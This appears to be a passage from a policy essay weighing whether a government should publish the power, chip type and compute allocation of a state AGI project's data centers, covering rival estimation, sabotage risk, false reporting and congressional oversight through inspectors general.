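If foreign analysts estimate a campus at 1,000 MW of IT power and their error is a factor of 1.4, the true value lies between about 710 and 1,400 MW. An official figure would remove only that uncertainty. The largest sites have grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, so an error of 1.4 times equals about five months of growth.

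The same campus would have about 0.8 million H100e if it used Amazon's chips, as New Carlisle does, and 1.2 million if it used Nvidia's, as Abilene does. Analysts who knew neither the exact power nor the chip type would have to allow for a range of 0.56 to 1.73 million. The table shows how much each disclosure would narrow that range.

| What the government publishes | Possible computing capacity | Top ÷ bottom |
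|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56–1.73 million H100e | 3.1 |
| Chip type only (Nvidia) | 0.88–1.73 million H100e | 2.0 |
| Power only | 0.79–1.24 million H100e | 1.6 |
| Power and chip type | 1.24 million H100e | 1.0 |

In this example the power figure narrows the range more than the chip type does. The chip type could matter more for a state with its own secret chips, because a rival would have no idea of their speed. Publishing the state's H100e total would reveal that speed to anyone who could measure the power from outside, so it would harm such a state much more than it would harm a government that bought from Nvidia.

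Even with exact figures for power and chips, the size of a training run could remain uncertain by almost a factor of nine, as in the calculation for Colossus 1. A rival could narrow that range only if the government also published how it divides its computing capacity. That division is the only item in the first table that an outsider can barely estimate, and publishing it would give a rival and an overseer the most new information.

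Expansion plans are also sensitive because advance notice could help a rival's suppliers slow the project. Harris and Harris report that most transformer substations contain parts made in China, and they expect Chinese deliveries to American data centers to slow down in a race. Chinese manufacturers already see the orders they receive, but a published plan could show them which orders matter to the project, and so which to delay. Where a site needs public permits, a government could limit this risk by publishing each expansion when it applies for them, since outsiders could find out then anyway.

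Power figures need similar care. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent UN policy, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which disclosing basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other sensitive information. The NSA made a similar argument about its water bills in Utah, and there is evidence to support this concern for some kinds of data. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from only the power consumption of the hardware running it. Tschirhart and Stockton also list analysis of a facility's power use among the methods that spies might try.

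Such an attack needs readings that track the hardware's power use over time. A capacity figure of 1,000 MW doesn't contain that detail, and neither does an annual average. The demonstration is therefore a good reason to keep detailed meter readings secret, but not to withhold total capacity.

### Whether official figures would help rivals too much

A rival could use one official figure to improve its estimates of other sites. Suppose it has measured the facility power of ten government sites correctly and divides by a peak PUE of 1.4, when the true value is 1.2. It will underestimate every site's IT power by 14 per cent. Random errors would partly cancel out across ten sites, but this error goes in the same direction each time, so if the sites have 10,000 MW of IT power in total, the rival will estimate about 8,600 MW. Once the government publishes the IT power of a single site, the rival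 can work out the true PUE and correct the other nine estimates.

However, rivals can already use published figures from Abilene and Memphis in this way, so figures from a state project that copied commercial designs would add little. They would add more if the project's designs were unusual, but even then the correction in the example equals only about two months of growth at the rate of the largest sites.

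An official total could also expose a concealed site if the government published a list of sites alongside it. If the total were 10,000 MW and the listed sites added up to 9,900, a rival would know to look for another 100 MW. Without the list, the rival would have to rely on its own estimates. Ten independent estimates, each with an error factor of 1.4, would give a total accurate to within roughly 11 per cent, or 1,100 MW, so a missing 100 MW would not stand out. A government that wants to keep a small site secret should therefore publish the total or the list, but not both, and if it publishes the list, it should say that the list is incomplete.

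A government that is behind in AI can benefit from ambiguity about the scale of its programme. If a rival cannot tell whether a campus has 700 or 1,400 MW, it may plan for the larger number and treat the weaker country with more caution. Publishing the true figure would end that advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage a rival's project if they see it moving towards superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If they are right, a project that looks larger than it is becomes more likely to be sabotaged. They warn that even rumours of a fortified data center could raise fears that a rival was preparing to gamble on superintelligence, and they want each side to know clearly how the other would respond. Their argument depends on states being willing to attack. If they are not, a government that is behind might still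 gain from being overestimated.

Overestimating a project can also push rivals to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for much of the project's haste. But an accurate figure could alarm a rival as much as an exaggerated one. Harris and Harris point out that China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure within days of the Stargate announcement. Officials probably need more than a few days to prepare a plan of that size, so the timing is only weak evidence that the American announcement caused it.

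### Published sites as targets

The most serious risk is that publishing sites could make them easier to attack. Harris and Harris expect a superintelligence data center to attract sabotage and even military strikes. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year, and they valued the facility at about $2 billion. Groups without satellites could afford such an attack, and a published address would help them.

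Keeping a site's purpose secret can also protect it, but not reliably. In 1991 Iraq's centrifuge site at Rashdiya escaped bombing because foreign governments did not recognise it, but Tarmiya was bombed even though they understood it no better.

This objection is much weaker against a national total than against a list of sites, because a total contains no addresses. The addresses of large commercial sites are already public, and Epoch's free data describe many of these sites. Harris and Harris also say that preventing the cheap attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of the site. They and Hendrycks and colleagues advise building far from towns, so that an attack would hurt fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a government could protect the largest data centers by burying them. They estimate that construction would take three to five times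 as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, while spies and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that openness can make attacks less likely. If rivals could inspect data centers, uncertainty about a site's purpose would not lead them to attack one that runs consumer services. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. But the same inspections would identify the state project to a rival that wanted to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, because the standoff they describe works only if each side can find and disable the other's project. A government that intends to win the race has a strong reason to withhold the purpose of each site, but much less reason to withhold the total capacity of all its sites.

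Their evidence on the risk of attack comes mostly from nuclear history. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Sabotage like Stuxnet depends on knowing the equipment inside a plant, which a figure for total power does not reveal. Stuxnet therefore supports secrecy about suppliers and control systems more than secrecy about scale.

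### False figures and missing information

A government could also publish false numbers, and a legislature that trusted them might be worse off than one that had no numbers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's scientists stress that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

Outside estimates limit how far a government can lie about a large site. If a site drew 1,000 MW and analysts estimated close to that, with an 80 per cent interval of 710 to 1,400 MW, they would notice a false claim of 400 MW but could not tell that a claim of 800 MW was false. About one honest figure in five would also fall outside the interval, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of a lie.

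Satellite images cannot expose false claims about how a project divides its capacity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing data centers with power meters that detect tampering and devices that monitor traffic between chips. Inspectors could then trust the readings without trusting the operator, but the meters would not show what the chips were computing. Some experts think verification hardware that rival states could trust might reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think this is impossible. For a domestic overseer, the simplest check is an auditor with access to the site and its records.

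An honest figure can also mislead if its unit is unclear, as with China's official totals. A useful disclosure would state whether power means IT or facility power, what numerical precision the government used to measure computing speed, and whether the figures include rented chips.

The remaining objection is that a project's scale does not show whether it is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project to measure how hard it is to control systems smarter than people and to stop if it cannot do so. Power figures cannot show whether a project is doing this. Scale does not show purpose either, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out about companies' data centers. A legislature that received only a power figure might believe it was overseeing the project while knowing little about the risks.

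This objection is correct, but scale can still help outsiders notice that something has changed. The same post suggests that someone might realise a company had far more computing capacity than its public products needed. Its author thinks this would be hard, because outsiders would have to know how much computation the models need and how heavily customers use them. An official capacity figure would not supply those numbers, but an official split between research and public services would supply most of what the calculation needs without revealing any model's design.

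### What a legislature could do with the figures

The most direct use of a published figure is to check what the money bought. At Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt, a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power costs about $38 billion, and the range of 710 to 1,400 MW corresponds to $27–53 billion. That uncertainty about power hardly matters to a rival's planners, but for a budget committee it is a $26 billion difference. If the project reported 700 MW after spending $38 billion, the committee could ask whether the project had overpaid or spent the money on something else.

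Appropriations alone might not show a project's size. Harris and Harris calculate that the $300 billion the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 was almost 20 per cent of federal discretionary spending. They doubt that the government could pay for a whole project and suggest that private investors should keep funding AI development in return for a share of the profits. Congress would then pay mainly for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. They also recommend "no-year" funding, which agencies can carry over between fiscal years, but acknowledge that it takes away some of Congress's power over the budget. Regular reports on capacity would restore some of the information that Congress usually gets from annual budget requests.

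Legislators could also use capacity figures to decide when a project needs closer attention. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or block training at each new level of computation. Technical staff would report regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever the computation behind their models grew by a set factor. She cites as precedents the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which required new tests after twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases respectively.

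These factors apply to "effective" computation, which includes gains from better algorithms, so hardware figures alone would miss some of the growth. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and Thiergart's sources estimate, a project that added no chips would still double its effective computation in about eight months and increase it sixfold in about 20. The legislature would therefore need a report from the project's technical staff as well as the published capacity.

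Capacity figures can also show when a legal threshold has become outdated. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025 required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1,000 MW campus with Abilene's chips, running at 35 per cent utilisation, would pass that threshold in about 32 hours. A legislator who knew the campus's capacity could see that such a rule would cover almost every serious training run there, and could raise the threshold or choose a different test.

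How a project divides its computing capacity could show whether it kept its promises on safety. Harris and Harris want a national project to reserve a significant computing budget for research on controlling AI. They report that departures of senior technical staff suggest OpenAI had not honoured its commitment to dedicate computing power to such research. A promise to reserve 10 per cent of the example campus's capacity would mean about 124,000 H100e. An auditor could check that number against the project's records of which teams used the machines.

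Published figures would also help legislators judge claims about a race. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the people who assess rivals from those who build the AGI, because builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. If the project's own capacity were public, legislators could compare it with the outside estimates and China's official total of about 2.4 million H100e in June 2026, and ask why a project that claimed to be behind needed to expand. China's total covers the whole country, however, and most of that capacity may have nothing to do with a state AGI project.

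American law already provides a way to publish such figures without releasing everything. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, can demand records and receive complaints from whistleblowers. The Secretary of Defense must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and a version without material that could threaten national security must become public within 60 days. The government has also appointed special inspectors general for narrower programmes, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one for an AGI project, because few auditors understand AI. The public version of this inspector's reports could include total power, chips and spending, while Congress would receive in confidence the division between training and other uses.
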